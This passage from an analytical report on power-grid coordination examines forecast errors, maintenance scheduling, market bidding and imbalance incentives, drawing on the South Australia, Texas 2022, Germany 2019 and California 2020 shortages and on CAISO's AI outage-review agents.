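The next day, AEMO saw a similar shortage coming and asked generators for more power, but the AER reports that none responded. The warning alone was not enough because no company found it worthwhile to act on it, so AEMO ordered Engie to run the Pelican Point turbine. The order triggered special pricing rules that led to high prices in New South Wales as well. According to the AER, the forecasts made four and twelve hours ahead that day were about 150 MW too high.

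AEMO had also received a wrong figure from Engie's subsidiary, which said Pelican Point could make 220 MW available on a day's notice when the true figure was 320 MW. The 100 MW difference happens to equal the cut that AEMO ordered. The Federal Court of Australia fined the subsidiary $900,000 but could not find that the correct figure would have made load shedding less likely. An AEMO manager testified that with the correct figure, staff would probably have called Engie soon after 3:18 pm. The judge accepted that they might have called earlier than they did, but could not say when.

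The two errors also made each other worse. The subsidiary argued that AEMO could order a generator to start only after declaring a level 2 or 3 shortage, which it first did at 5:13 pm. One of the subsidiary's engineers estimated that the turbine needed at least two hours, so an order at 5:13 would have produced the extra power no earlier than 7:13, after everyone had been reconnected. On this account, AEMO needed a better demand forecast to be allowed to act in time and a correct availability figure to know which generator to call on.

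Better forecasts would not have prevented the failures at Port Lincoln, the boiler leak that kept another unit out of service, or the software error at the network company that disconnected about 200 MW more than AEMO had ordered. An accurate forecast by early afternoon, followed by a prompt order to Pelican Point, could well have avoided the cut, but the forecast alone would probably not have been enough. In the record of the Parliament of South Australia (2017), a state minister went further than the evidence supports, calling the load shedding, which affected 90,000 people, "completely unnecessary and entirely avoidable" because capacity was standing idle.

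### Passing on ranges and scenarios

The most direct way to preserve uncertainty is to send the whole distribution, so that the bidding agent can find its 80 MW figure and the maintenance agent its 20 MW figure. Australia made a change of this kind to its warnings. In the *National Electricity Amendment (Declaration of lack of reserve conditions) Rule 2017* (2017), the AEMC, which writes the country's electricity market rules, required AEMO to base them on the probability of load shedding, with "a prudent allowance for forecasting error". The new process began on 15 February 2018 (AEMO, 2018). AEMO now converts the chance of a forecast error into megawatts, which can trigger a level 2 warning earlier. On the afternoon of the load shedding, an allowance that raised the 200 MW threshold by more than 26 MW would have produced a warning at 4 pm.

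This caution produces false alarms. If AEMO warns whenever the chance of a shortage reaches 10%, up to nine in ten of those warnings will not be followed by a shortage, and companies may start to ignore them or pay for gas they don't need. The allowance also needs updating. AEMO replaced its statistical model with a machine-learning one that estimates the range of likely errors directly (*Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines*, 2024).

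A battery that covers one bad hour has less energy left for the next, so its owner needs to know whether bad hours are likely to come one at a time or all together. A separate range for each hour, such as "between 20 and 100 MW", doesn't provide that information. *Scenarios* provide it by describing several complete days, each with its own probability. They take more computing because an agent has to test its plan against each one, and the set may still leave out rare combinations.

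### Time stamps and expiry times

Agents can avoid mixing old and new forecasts if each forecast is labelled with its source, issue time and expiry time. The campus simulation by Muszynski and colleagues goes further and synchronizes the agents. A central program sends out a clock signal, and at the end of each step every agent reports its state to a shared register that the others can read. The agents have to wait for each signal before they continue, which is easier in a simulation than among competing companies.

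A time stamp can also make an old figure look new. AEMO's system made generators fill in every field each time they sent an update, so Pelican Point kept resubmitting its 220 MW figure without anyone reconsidering it. A useful stamp would record when someone last checked the figure as well as when they sent it. A new forecast can also be worse than an old one, like the 4 pm wind forecast in South Australia, or wrong, like the zeros that reached AEMO in August 2025. Agents therefore need a fallback for when a forecast expires or looks implausible.

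Collecting up-to-date information also takes staff time. During a shortage, AEMO now contacts every scheduled generator in the region instead of relying on their submitted figures. The Federal Court of Australia heard that these calls occupy control-room staff when they are busiest and may delay other responses.

### Forecasting how the other agents will respond

Neither ranges nor time stamps would help the fifty batteries, whose forecast was accurate until they acted on it. Here the forecaster has to predict what the agents will do with the forecast. One method that Doh Dinga and colleagues describe is to ask them. A coordinator announces a price for each hour, and each agent replies with the schedule it would choose at those prices. The coordinator adds up the schedules, adjusts the prices and asks again. In simplified form, the price in each hour changes as follows:

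new price = old price − ρ × I

Here I is the surplus of supply over demand, divided by the number of participants, and ρ sets how strongly the price reacts. When demand exceeds supply, I is negative and the price rises. To stop all the agents from jumping to the next hour together, the method also penalises large changes between rounds. The batteries could then settle on charging at 1 MW in both hours, which puts 50 MW on the feeder in each hour. But the researchers' model has no feeder limits, so applying the method here would first require adding the 60 MW limit and a price for using the line.

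Each agent has to recalculate its whole schedule in every round, and a coordinator who sees enough of the replies may be able to infer the agents' private costs. The process may also never settle, especially when equipment can only be on or off. Batteries that must charge at either 2 MW or nothing could keep switching their charging between 3 am and 4 am until planning time runs out.

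## How maintenance outages collide with capacity already promised

Power station maintenance dates are hard to move, even when they conflict with power that a company has already sold or capacity that the system operator is counting on. While a battery owner can delay charging by an hour at almost no cost, a power station owner who delays an overhaul has to find another crew, and the worn part keeps wearing in the meantime.

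### Choosing a date for a repair

Suppose sensors detect a developing fault in a gas unit. The repair takes a week, and the owner loses the profit the unit would have made in that time. Winter is ending, so prices and the lost profit fall each week. But the longer the unit runs, the more likely it is to break down before the repair, which would cost an extra €5 million.

| Week of repair | Profit lost | Chance of earlier breakdown | Expected breakdown cost | Total |
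|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €900,000 | 0% | €0 | €900,000 |
| 2 | €800,000 | 1% | €50,000 | €850,000 |
| 3 | €500,000 | 3% | €150,000 | €650,000 |
| 4 | €400,000 | 7% | €350,000 | €750,000 |
| 5 | €300,000 | 15% | €750,000 | €1,050,000 |

Week 3 is the best time for the repair. If the only qualified crew is free in weeks 1 and 4, the maintenance agent books week 4 at an extra cost of €100,000. If a spare part then arrives late and the repair slips to week 5, a breakdown is five times as likely as with a repair in week 3.

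The other agents see little of the risk that builds as maintenance is delayed. The bidding agent sees a working unit with power to sell. A system operator that asks the owner to delay maintenance gets two more weeks of capacity, but it may not know how much the risk has grown.

### Why owners choose the same weeks

Suppose ten companies each own a 300 MW unit, and four of the units need a week's repair this spring. A repair costs its owner €500,000 in lost profit in the cheapest week and €520,000 in the week after, so all four owners choose the cheapest week. The companies have together promised their customers 2,200 MW at the peak of that week and 2,250 MW at the peak of the next. With four units out in the cheapest week, only 1,800 MW is available, 400 MW less than promised.

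With two repairs in each week, 2,400 MW would be available both times. The four owners would lose only €40,000 more between them.

An owner who expected a shortage to raise the price in the cheapest week would choose another date. But the owner would have to know the other three owners' plans before booking a crew to predict that shortage. A company with several plants might welcome the shortage because it could sell power from its remaining units at a higher price. So somebody has to compare all the plans and be able to get some changed.

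### Negotiating dates with the system operator

In *Multi-agent maintenance scheduling based on the coordination between central operator and decentralized producers* (2020), Rokhforoz, Gjorgiev and colleagues have the system operator coordinate maintenance but let the owners choose their own dates. In their model, sensors detect a fault in a unit, and software predicts a range of possible failure dates and the probability of each. The cost of running the faulty unit grows exponentially until it fails. Each owner proposes the repair dates that give it the highest expected profit.

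The operator tests the proposals against demand and line capacity. If it can't accept them all, it favours the units closest to failure and rejects the others. An owner faces a penalty, γ, if it proposes a rejected date again, so it recalculates and proposes a different one. The rounds continue until the operator can accept every proposal.

A rejected date keeps its penalty in all later rounds. This prevents the maintenance and bidding agents from endlessly reversing their decisions, as they did in the earlier example. But a date can remain penalised even after another owner has moved away and made room for it.

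The simulation covered a year on a standard 39-node test network modelled on New England. Its ten generating units have a total capacity of 7,367 MW, and demand peaks at 6,254 MW. Failure rates were set fairly high so that conflicts would occur. In the first round, the operator rejected the proposed maintenance dates for units 7 and 10 and set penalties of $200,000 and $800,000 respectively. In the second, it accepted unit 7's new dates but rejected unit 10's and set a penalty of $400,000. In the third, it accepted all the dates. If every unit had instead run until its expected failure date, the repairs of two units would have left demand unmet.

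Once all the owners have agreed, none of them pays a penalty, and the operator never has to pay them to move their outages. Unit 10's final schedule had an expected profit of $1,455,800. Its first proposal would have earned about $1,462,900 without the penalty, so moving cost it only about $7,000. The test was fairly easy because the owner had another date that was almost as good. An owner with a single crew booking might have been unable to move its outage.

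Rokhforoz and colleagues prove that the negotiation reaches an agreement if two assumptions hold. Demand must be manageable with any one unit out of service, and there must be enough time between fault and failure to repair the units one after another. If ten units that each take two weeks to repair all developed faults together, the second assumption would require 20 weeks' warning. The researchers consider such a coincidence unrealistic and both assumptions reasonable for most power systems.

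No proof is given that owners will report honestly. The operator's priority for a unit is roughly one divided by the time left until its predicted failure. Suppose units A and B both want the same week. A is expected to fail ten weeks later, which gives it a priority of 0.1, and B five weeks later, which gives it 0.2, so B gets the week. If A's owner falsely claims that failure is only four weeks away, A's priority rises to 0.25 and B has to move. If B's crew has no other free week before the failure date, B breaks down. The penalty wouldn't deter A's owner, because it applies to rejected dates and A's date has been accepted.

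The operator could ask for sensor records or send an inspector. The researchers criticise central planning for requiring private information, but their own operator needs a good deal of it too. It uses each unit's failure forecast to set priorities and would have to know the unit's profits and costs to make γ large enough.

### Conflicting outages in European law

European system operators have stronger powers than the one in the simulation. Under the European Commission's system operation rules, an *outage planning incompatibility* exists when a combination of outages would break the network's security limits, given the best forecast of grid conditions. The combination can include power plants, lines and large consumers. The operator must first account for any remedies that cost it nothing, such as switching power onto another route.

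Suppose a city uses 900 MW. A local plant can supply 400 MW, and two lines can each bring in 500 MW. The city can manage without the plant or one of the lines, but if the plant and a line are out at once, only 500 MW is available. (Real security rules are stricter, because the network must also withstand a further fault.) The plant's owner and the network company could each make a good maintenance plan and still leave the city short of power if their outages overlap.

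*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, Article 95* (2017) requires the year-ahead check described in the first section, which system operators use to look for these conflicts. Where outages affect several countries, regional coordinators can recommend solutions, but each operator decides whether to follow them and remains responsible for its own grid. As a last resort, an operator can write an owner's plan itself, whereas the simulated operator could only refuse dates and wait for better ones.

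In Elia's design for Belgium, either the operator or the plant's planner can ask to move an overhaul, and the resulting costs are reimbursable if they are reasonable, demonstrable and directly related to the change. Having to document the costs makes it harder for an owner to exaggerate them. But the rule probably works better for invoiced costs, such as a cancelled crew, than for a higher chance of breakdown.

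### Texas, May 2022

In May 2022, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, postponed maintenance to get through a spell of unusually early heat, and several plants then broke down. Texas needs its power stations most in summer heat and winter freezes, so owners do most of their overhauls in spring and autumn. According to Industrial Info (2022), a market-intelligence firm, about 5,000 to 7,000 MW of thermal plant was out for maintenance around 12 May, which was ordinary for spring, when the firm normally counts 6,000 to 7,000 MW.

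ERCOT was already seeking more control over outages. Previously, its approval was required only for outages that owners requested 45 days or less in advance, according to Austin Journal. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Board of Directors Briefs* (2022) reported that ERCOT's board backed a rule on 28 April letting ERCOT approve or deny all planned generation outages. Michele Richmond, who heads an association of Texas generating companies, warned that plants denied time for maintenance might break down more often.

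ERCOT can withdraw its approval of an outage only if it believes it can't otherwise meet reliability standards and has tried all other reasonable options, according to the rule in its *PRS Report* (2022). It also issues an advance notice of the possible shortage. ERCOT's operations report for May (2022) lists three such notices. After the notices of 3 and 5 May, ERCOT found that it needed no additional capacity and ordered no postponements. The third notice, issued on 11 May, covered 13 to 16 May. At 10 am on 12 May, ERCOT used its power to change the outage schedule. The order applied to one generator, according to *System Operations Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's director of operations planning (Billo, 2022).

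On 13 May, Texas's major cities were 6 to 12°F hotter than normal. Billo reports that seven thermal units broke down between 11:30 am and 4 pm, taking about 3,100 MW offline. ERCOT's count that afternoon was six plants and 2,900 MW, and Bloomberg's *Texas Calls for Power Conservation After Six Generators Fail* reports that all of it was gas-fired. From 4 pm to 8 pm, wind farms produced 1,100 to 3,500 MW less than the 6 am forecast. ERCOT called on reserves from about 2:45 pm until 8 pm and asked Texans to use less power. Prices in Houston briefly passed $5,000 per MWh, but ERCOT did not have to disconnect any customers.

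### Did the postponements cause the breakdowns?

At least one of the plants that broke down had been due for maintenance. The energy company Calpine told The Texas Tribune (2022) that ERCOT cancelled a plant's major overhaul on 12 May, the day before it was due to start, and that the plant failed on 13 May. The date suggests that this was the generator in Billo's account. Richmond said that several other plants also failed after their owners agreed to ERCOT's requests to postpone maintenance. This is compatible with ERCOT's record of a single order, because owners can agree to informal requests without being ordered to.

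An ERCOT spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the failures had nothing to do with the maintenance delays. Four days later, a spokesperson said he was checking. At a press conference that day, the heads of ERCOT and the state regulator called the failures a "coincidence" without saying what caused them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *ERCOT, PUC express confidence in Texas' power grid heading into summer* (2022).

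Postponing the outage at Calpine's plant can have done only limited harm that afternoon, because the plant would have been out of service on 13 May anyway if ERCOT had left the schedule alone. One extra day of running probably added little wear, so the fault may well have existed already. Keeping the plant available was a reasonable risk, provided ERCOT didn't treat its output as certain.

A plant's failure one day after its cancelled overhaul does not prove that the delay was to blame. Thermal plants were producing 50,703 MW at 4 pm, according to ERCOT's *Statement by Electric Reliability Council of Texas Interim CEO, Brad Jones* (2022), so the seven units that failed made up roughly 6% of the thermal capacity that had been running. If the breakdowns had been random, a given plant would have had about a 6% chance of being among them. Such a failure would be unlikely by chance alone, but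 plants due for an overhaul are also more worn than others and would fail more often even without a delay.

A longer postponement could have done more damage. An overhaul originally planned for late April might have been finished by 13 May, in which case the delay meant that a worn plant was running that day instead of a freshly repaired one. Checking this would require knowing each unit's original maintenance dates, which part failed and whether the overhaul would have replaced it. Billo's presentation includes none of this information. ERCOT's *Minutes of the Technical Advisory Committee (TAC) Meeting* (2022) show that the committee postponed its review of the day's events from 25 May to June.

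At least one plant whose maintenance had been postponed failed while ERCOT was relying on it, but public evidence doesn't establish that postponement caused any of the failures. The *Assessment of Reliability Performance* (2023) from Texas RE, which monitors grid reliability in the state, shows that outage rates at conventional plants continued to rise in 2022, which could have many causes besides postponed maintenance.

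### What a postponement leaves for later

A plant that gets through the hot day with its overhaul postponed still needs the overhaul. In the example at the start of this section, moving the repair from week 3 to week 5 raises the chance of a breakdown from 3% to 15%, and the unit still has to stop for a week afterwards. The overhaul may also happen much later than the operator intended. Officials at several power companies told The Texas Tribune that qualified repair crews are scarce and travel the country during the milder months, so a crew sent away in May may not be free again before the summer.

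Daniel Cohan, an engineering professor at Rice University, worried that deferring maintenance would make plants more vulnerable in summer, when ERCOT expected record demand of 77,317 MW. Peter Lake, the head of the state regulator, told Utility Dive that he had "no concerns at all" that keeping plants ready to run could lead to more failures. Cohan's worry seems better founded. An operator that overrides the maintenance agent gains capacity now but may lose it later, when the need is greater. The operator should therefore agree on a new date with the owner and the crew before cancelling the old one, and keep enough reserves to replace the unit if it fails.

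A limit set in advance would make such last-minute orders less common. That May, ERCOT was working on a daily maximum for the total capacity in planned outages. In the example with ten companies, a limit of 800 MW in the cheapest week would let two 300 MW units stop and send the other two owners to another week before they had booked crews. The companies would then have to settle who gets the space. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2022) on the new outage rule argues that nuclear plants have little choice over their dates, so ERCOT should accept their outages and fit the others around them. A limit calculated months ahead can also be too high if summer weather arrives in May.

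### AI agents that review outage requests

Checking every request against all the others takes a lot of work. The California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which also oversees grid reliability across much of the western United States, now uses AI agents for part of it. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes the system and reports results that the California ISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan presented at an engineering conference in Montreal. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which built the system with the California ISO, so these are the vendor's figures.

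Every day, the operator receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts across several teams spend around 40 hours in total reviewing the requests for one day. Planning starts 90 to 120 days ahead, and by the day itself each request must be complete and correctly modelled.

The system divides the review among several agents, which share information through a central program:

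- A workflow agent examines the next day's outages every night and flags anything unusual.
- An advisor agent answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, and cites its sources.
- A "recon" agent watches critical outages and warns staff when changing conditions create a risk.
- Other agents combine these tasks and start work when an event or the central program triggers them.

According to Khuhro, the nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. It checks how each outage is modelled and how it might affect the market, and compares it with earlier outages. Staff can also see in one place how much spare capacity each area of the grid has left, which they couldn't do before. That could help them notice when several owners choose the same week.

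Human reviewers still see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision, so the eight minutes do not replace the 40 hours. Khuhro doesn't report how much of their time the system saves, or how often it misses a conflict. When an audience member at the conference asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing the AI's results with those of established methods and keeping people involved as a second check. That check is only useful if reviewers also examine some of the requests that the agents did not flag.

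A faster review could have shown ERCOT sooner which outages clashed with the heat forecast, but ERCOT also needed to know each machine's condition to judge which outages could safely wait.

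## How market bids promise power that cannot be delivered

Even a well-planned outage causes trouble if the agent selling the plant's output doesn't allow for it. The auction usually can't detect the mistake because a standard bid omits much of the information that would reveal it.

### What a bid leaves out

A simple bid, such as 100 MW at €80 per MWh from 6 pm to 7 pm in the Belgian pricing zone, doesn't show whether the unit is already running, how long it takes to start or how fast it can change its output.

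Suppose a 100 MW gas unit needs three hours to start and can change its output by 50 MW an hour. Its owner offers 100 MW in every hour of the evening, and the auction accepts the offers for 6 pm and 8 pm but not the one for 7 pm. The unit could deliver either sale alone, but it can't stop and restart within an hour, so to deliver both it has to produce at least 50 MW at 7 pm that nobody has bought. European exchanges let sellers avoid this by linking several hours in an all-or-nothing block. Even then, a bid doesn't show whether a gas unit's owner has bought gas, which the idle turbine at Pelican Point lacked, or whether a battery's owner has promised the same stored energy to someone else.

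Bids also omit the location within the zone. If the market treats the zone as a single point, the two wind farms in the earlier example can each sell 80 MW, even though their shared line carries only 100 MW.

Owners also have to recover the cost of starting a unit, and some markets force them to include it in their energy price (Sioshansi and Nicholson, 2011, *Towards Equilibrium Offers in Unit Commitment Auctions with Nonconvex Costs*). Say the gas unit costs €12,000 to start and €50 per MWh to run. An owner who expects to sell 100 MW for four hours spreads the €12,000 over 400 MWh and asks for €80 per MWh. If the auction accepts only one of those hours, the owner earns €8,000 but has to spend €17,000 to deliver the power, a loss of €9,000. Even though the owner made the offer in good faith, it is individually rational to leave the unit off and pay for the imbalance whenever the imbalance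 price is below €170 per MWh.

### Who decides which units run

Owners choose which units to start in much of Europe and Australia (*self-commitment*), while the system operator chooses in New England and California (*central commitment*). Under central commitment, owners usually submit a three-part offer: the cost of starting the unit, the cost of keeping it running at any output, and a price for each megawatt-hour. They also report limits such as minimum output and ramp rate. The operator's program searches for the cheapest schedule that meets demand within these limits. If the operator needed the gas unit above for one hour at €80 per megawatt-hour, it would typically pay the owner €8,000 for the energy and a *make-whole payment* of €9,000 for the remaining cost.

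Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill's *The Cost of Anarchy in Self-Commitment Based Electricity Markets* measures the cost of self-commitment by simulating a day in February 2005 with offers from 276 New England units, assuming the offers were truthful. In the centralized version, a program chose the cheapest schedule. In the self-commitment version, an auctioneer announced a price for each hour, and each unit chose its most profitable schedule at those prices. The auctioneer then lowered the prices as far as possible while still attracting enough supply.

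| | Central commitment | Self-commitment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the units | $5.76 million | $6.00 million | +4.3% |
| Payments to owners | $16.08 million | $25.06 million | +55.9% |
| Owners' profit | $10.32 million | $19.06 million | +84.7% |

The central schedule used 108 units, and 73 of them ran the same way under self-commitment. The extra cost of about $245,000 came from how output was divided among the other 35, and would amount to nearly $90 million a year if that day were typical. Payments rose much more than costs because the price had to be high enough to persuade enough owners to start their units, and every seller received that price. Duggan and Sioshansi (2019) note that these extra profits might help owners recover their investments, although they come from a flaw in how the market pays generators and not from scarcity.

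The simulation doesn't show how often self-commitment produces an infeasible plan. Both versions had to meet demand in full, and neither included transmission limits or reserves. The simulated owners also predicted one another's decisions perfectly, which probably makes self-commitment look better than it is. On the other hand, the model treated every unit as independent, whereas a real company can coordinate its own plants.

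Central commitment has a different weakness, because its schedule depends on owners submitting accurate data. Sioshansi and colleagues cite work showing that an owner can profit by misstating how fast a unit can ramp. Two schedules with almost the same total cost can also give individual owners very different profits, so each owner has a reason to adjust its figures until the software selects its unit. Generators in Britain's original electricity pool had access to the scheduling software and could work out which false figures were most profitable. Britain later replaced the pool with a market based on self-commitment.

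### When it pays to be short

A company is *short* when it has sold more power than it has produced or bought. A supplier is also short if its customers use more than it bought for them. The company can cover the gap by buying power or starting a plant, or it can do nothing and pay the imbalance price. For each missing megawatt-hour,

gain from staying short = cost of covering − expected imbalance price

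A seller that has sold more power than it can deliver saves money by staying short whenever the expected imbalance price is lower than the cost of covering the shortfall. A trader without a power station can profit in a similar way by selling power it never intends to deliver at the market price, then paying a lower imbalance price for it.

The company has to decide before it knows the imbalance price. Suppose covering the shortfall costs €300 per MWh, and the imbalance price has an 80% chance of being €100 and a 20% chance of being €1,000. The expected price is €280, so staying short saves €20 per MWh on average. But the €1,000 price occurs when the whole system lacks power. If ten companies make the same calculation from the same public data, the operator has to replace all ten shortfalls when that is hardest to do.

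### Germany, June 2019

On 6, 12 and 25 June 2019, the German grid was seriously short of power. On 12 June the shortage exceeded the four transmission system operators' entire reserve of 2,898 MW from about 10 am to 4 pm and peaked at about 9,700 MW, according to a decision by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, *Beschluss Az. BK6-19-217*, 2019). The operators used all their reserves, switched off industrial customers that had agreed to this, bought power on the exchange and got help from neighbouring countries.

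Germany had enough power stations on 25 June. The government's answer to a parliamentary question, *Gefährdung der Versorgungssicherheit durch Engpässe in der Stromerzeugung* (2019), reports that 7,000 MW of generating capacity and flexible demand was still available on the market that day.

German companies are responsible for *balancing groups*, accounts in which supply and use must match in every quarter-hour. On 12 June, power for the quarter-hour from 11:45 to noon traded at up to €1,300 per MWh, but the imbalance price was €376.57. A company that was 100 MW short for those 15 minutes could save about €23,000 by paying the imbalance price instead of buying the missing 25 MWh at the top price. The final imbalance price came out much later, but the Bundesnetzagentur found that companies could estimate it fairly well from published data, and they could also buy forecasts of it.

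The imbalance price was supposed to discourage this. During a shortage, it could not fall below the average price of hourly contracts on the intraday market. But companies mostly corrected their positions with quarter-hour contracts, which had become far more expensive. The average for hourly contracts from 11 am to noon was €114.05, so the floor had no effect.

A surcharge of 50%, with a minimum of €100 per MWh, applied when the operators used more than 80% of their reserve. But when they brought in emergency supplies, they needed less of the reserve and the surcharge stopped. It applied in only 10 of the 24 quarter-hours in which the shortage exceeded the reserve.

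An earlier reform had also kept the imbalance price low. On 17 October 2017, the imbalance price exceeded €20,000 per MWh in two quarter-hours because some reserve providers had asked for €77,777. To protect companies from such prices, the regulator changed the reserve auctions in 2018 so that providers with high energy prices were less likely to win. Reserve energy became cheaper, which lowered the imbalance price and weakened the incentive to balance.

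Forecast errors also contributed to the shortages. The operators' first analysis, *Systembilanzabweichung 06.06.19, 12.06.19, 25/26.06.19* (2019), attributed much of the shortage on 6 and 12 June to errors in wind forecasts during a fast-moving storm. The operators found no such errors on 25 June and concluded that trading behaviour was decisive that day. They asked for an investigation into whether sellers had physically delivered the power that the operators had bought on the exchange to fill the gap.

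The government told parliament that errors in renewable forecasts could not explain the June shortages. The Bundesnetzagentur concluded more cautiously that forecast errors alone could not explain them, which fits the operators' analysis better. On the first two days, forecast errors probably caused part of the shortage, and the low imbalance price gave companies little reason to cover it.

Proceedings against individual companies support this explanation. Bundesnetzagentur (2020) found that five companies had failed to balance their groups properly, and ruled that companies may not include unavailable energy in their generation forecasts. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) announced fines of €200,000 for Energi Danmark and €175,000 for Optimax Energy for offering power they neither had nor intended to obtain. Both fines were still open to appeal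 at the time. The larger fine is roughly what a seller would gain on 870 MW for one quarter-hour at the widest price difference of 12 June. A fine of that size does little to deter a large trader unless detection is likely, and in 2019 operators could wait up to six weeks for the data on each balancing group.

The regulator changed two parts of the price formula:

| | June 2019 | New rule |
|---|---|---|
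| Surcharge | Applies when operators use more than 80% of their reserve | Applies when the total imbalance they have to correct exceeds 80% of their reserve (from February 2020) |
| Link to market prices | Average price of hourly contracts | Index based mainly on quarter-hour trades, with a mark-up during shortages (approved May 2020) |

The regulator acknowledged that changing the surcharge alone would not have removed the incentive in June 2019. The €376.57 already included the surcharge. The Bundesnetzagentur's *New regulation for the calculation of the electricity imbalance price* (2020) describes the link to quarter-hour prices, which addresses the main cause more directly. However, an index of many trades can still be lower than the highest price a seller gets.

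### California, August 2020

California's grid operator, CAISO, used central commitment, but customers still lost power on two evenings during a heatwave. On 14 August 2020, between 6 and 7 pm, CAISO ordered utilities to disconnect about 1,000 MW of demand. They began reconnecting customers about an hour later. The next day, CAISO ordered them to disconnect 500 MW at 6:28 pm, according to the *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (2020) from FERC, the US federal energy regulator. All generation was already online. CAISO cancelled the order 20 minutes later, after wind power had risen by more than 500 MW.

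CAISO, the grid operator, and two state energy agencies, the CPUC and the CEC, jointly conducted the official investigation of the August 2020 outages. Their *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) attributed the outages to inadequate planning for extreme heat, a lack of resources that could be relied on in the early evening, and day-ahead market practices that made the shortage worse. CAISO's *Final Root Cause Analysis of the August 2020 Outages Posted* (2021) announced that further analysis had confirmed these findings.

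California required suppliers to arrange enough capacity to meet the peak demand expected in one year out of two, plus a 15% margin. The rules credited solar farms with output they could not provide as the sun went down. On 14 August, total demand peaked at 4:56 pm, but *net demand*, the part that wind and solar don't cover, peaked at 6:51 pm.

Meanwhile, the day-ahead market appeared to have power to spare. Suppliers had bought 3,386 MW less than their customers used at the time of peak demand on 14 August. About 1,000 MW of this shortfall matches the error in CAISO's own forecast, but CAISO had expected the rest of the demand. CAISO's *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020), by its independent market monitor, shows that suppliers offered to pay very high prices, or any price, for the power they did request, so they don't seem to have been waiting for a lower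 price. Old data may partly explain the shortfall. In testimony to the state regulator, the consumer group UCAN quoted the final analysis as calling for utilities to give other suppliers customer-usage data more often, so that those suppliers could schedule demand more accurately.

Financial bids then helped hide the gap. A trader can sell *virtual supply* in California's day-ahead market without owning a power station, but must buy it back at the real-time price. These trades normally help bring the day-ahead and real-time prices closer, but they produce no electricity.

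In a small example, plants can produce 1,000 MW and local customers will use 950 MW, but their suppliers buy only 900 MW. Traders sell 50 MW of virtual supply, and exporters buy 150 MW. The market balances at 1,050 MW. In the evening, the virtual supply is gone and the plants have to serve 950 MW of local demand and 150 MW of exports, 100 MW more than they can produce. The unscheduled demand and the virtual supply each account for half of the shortfall.

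After the market runs, CAISO does a capacity check that should catch such a gap, but an earlier software change caused the check to approve exports not backed by physical supply. Exports to the Southwest averaged about 2,900 MW on the two evenings. CAISO cut only about 90 MW of exports on the first day and 30 MW on the second.

The figures below come from the market monitor and the root-cause analysis. They overlap and can't simply be added up.

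| Factor | Size | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar output below credited capacity | About 2,490 MW | Less supply |
| Unavailable gas-fired capacity | About 1,870 MW | Less supply |
| Reduced line capacity from the Pacific Northwest | About 650 MW | Fewer imports |
| Demand not bought day-ahead, at the net-demand peak | 1,792 MW on 14 August; 3,219 MW on 15 August | More apparent room for exports |
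| Exports to the Southwest | About 2,900 MW | More demand on California's supply |

Accurate bids from the suppliers would mainly have reduced exports. They would not have brought many more gas plants into service, because CAISO had already committed all the available ones except a single unit returning from an outage. The suppliers' low bids did not increase electricity use.

California might have avoided the power cuts by exporting less. During the cuts, CAISO received an average of 1,346 MW on the first evening and 530 MW on the second through a real-time market with other western grids. Even if stopping the 2,900 MW of exports had ended all of these imports, the net gain would have exceeded the 1,000 MW and 500 MW that CAISO disconnected. But its neighbours were also in the heatwave, and some of their customers might have lost power instead. Too little evening capacity exposed the region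 to a shortage, and the bidding errors probably had a large influence on where it fell.

CAISO's market monitor found no evidence of manipulation and considered capacity requirements the most important thing to fix. It also credited changes to the capacity check and to export priorities with improving supply during another heatwave in early September, when there were no further cuts. Consumers were also saving electricity by then, so the rule changes alone don't explain why there were no further cuts.

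### Do imbalance penalties solve the problem?

If a company pays the full cost of every megawatt-hour it fails to deliver, there seems to be little reason for anyone else to check its bids. This works when the imbalance price equals the cost of the last megawatt-hour the operator has to find. Suppose a company is one megawatt-hour short and could cover the shortfall for €200, while replacing it would cost the operator €400. At an imbalance price of €150, the company stays short and saves €50, but the system spends €200 more than necessary. At an imbalance price of €400, the company covers the shortfall itself.

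A penalty can be too high. If a company can cover its shortfall only at €600 and the operator can cover it for €400, the company should pay a €400 penalty and leave the job to the operator. A €1,000 penalty would make it spend the €600 instead, €200 more than necessary. Very high penalties can also bankrupt a small company after an honest forecast error, which is why Germany tried to lower them after 2017.

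There is some evidence that higher imbalance prices improve companies' behaviour. After Germany returned to its old reserve auctions at the end of July 2019, the federal government reported higher imbalance prices and a "disciplining effect" on companies. But it wrote this on 13 August, about two weeks later, so there had been little time to test the effect.

BDEW (2019), the German energy industry's association, suggested that operators buy more reserve. The operators roughly doubled one type, from 1,006 to 1,952 MW, but the Bundesnetzagentur argued that holding enough for another shortage like that of June 2019 would be extremely inefficient. This seems right, because power stations had spare capacity during that shortage.

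A penalty doesn't give a bidding agent the information it lacks about outages. In the earlier example with two gas units, the agent was right to sell the full 240 MW as long as the chance of an outage was below 12%. Raising the imbalance price from €300 to €1,000 lowers that threshold to about 3%. If the chance is 10%, the agent now sells only 160 MW, and on nine days out of ten it holds back 80 MW that the company could have delivered. Telling the agent about the outage would prevent both overselling and needless withholding.

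Requiring companies to submit balanced schedules also does not reveal an error that nobody has noticed. When the regulator proposed requiring these schedules 15 minutes before delivery, the trade association bne (2019) objected that such a schedule shows only a company's trading position at that moment and may be out of date when it arrives.

As more small agents respond to prices, the operator also has to predict their reactions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026) simulates a grid in which the owners of batteries and solar panels trade for profit and don't have to follow the operator's schedule. The operator influences them through prices and keeps reserves for imbalances that prices don't correct. Each side's decisions change what is best for the other. Language models acting as bidders could add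 further strategies.

Even a perfect price can't raise output beyond the capacity available at the time. If customers want 1,000 MW and every available plant is running at full output to produce 950 MW, a company that is 50 MW short can cover its shortfall only by buying power from another company, which then becomes short itself. Some customers can still use less in response to the price, but the price signal had to come six hours earlier to bring on a plant that takes six hours to start, and years earlier to get a new one built.

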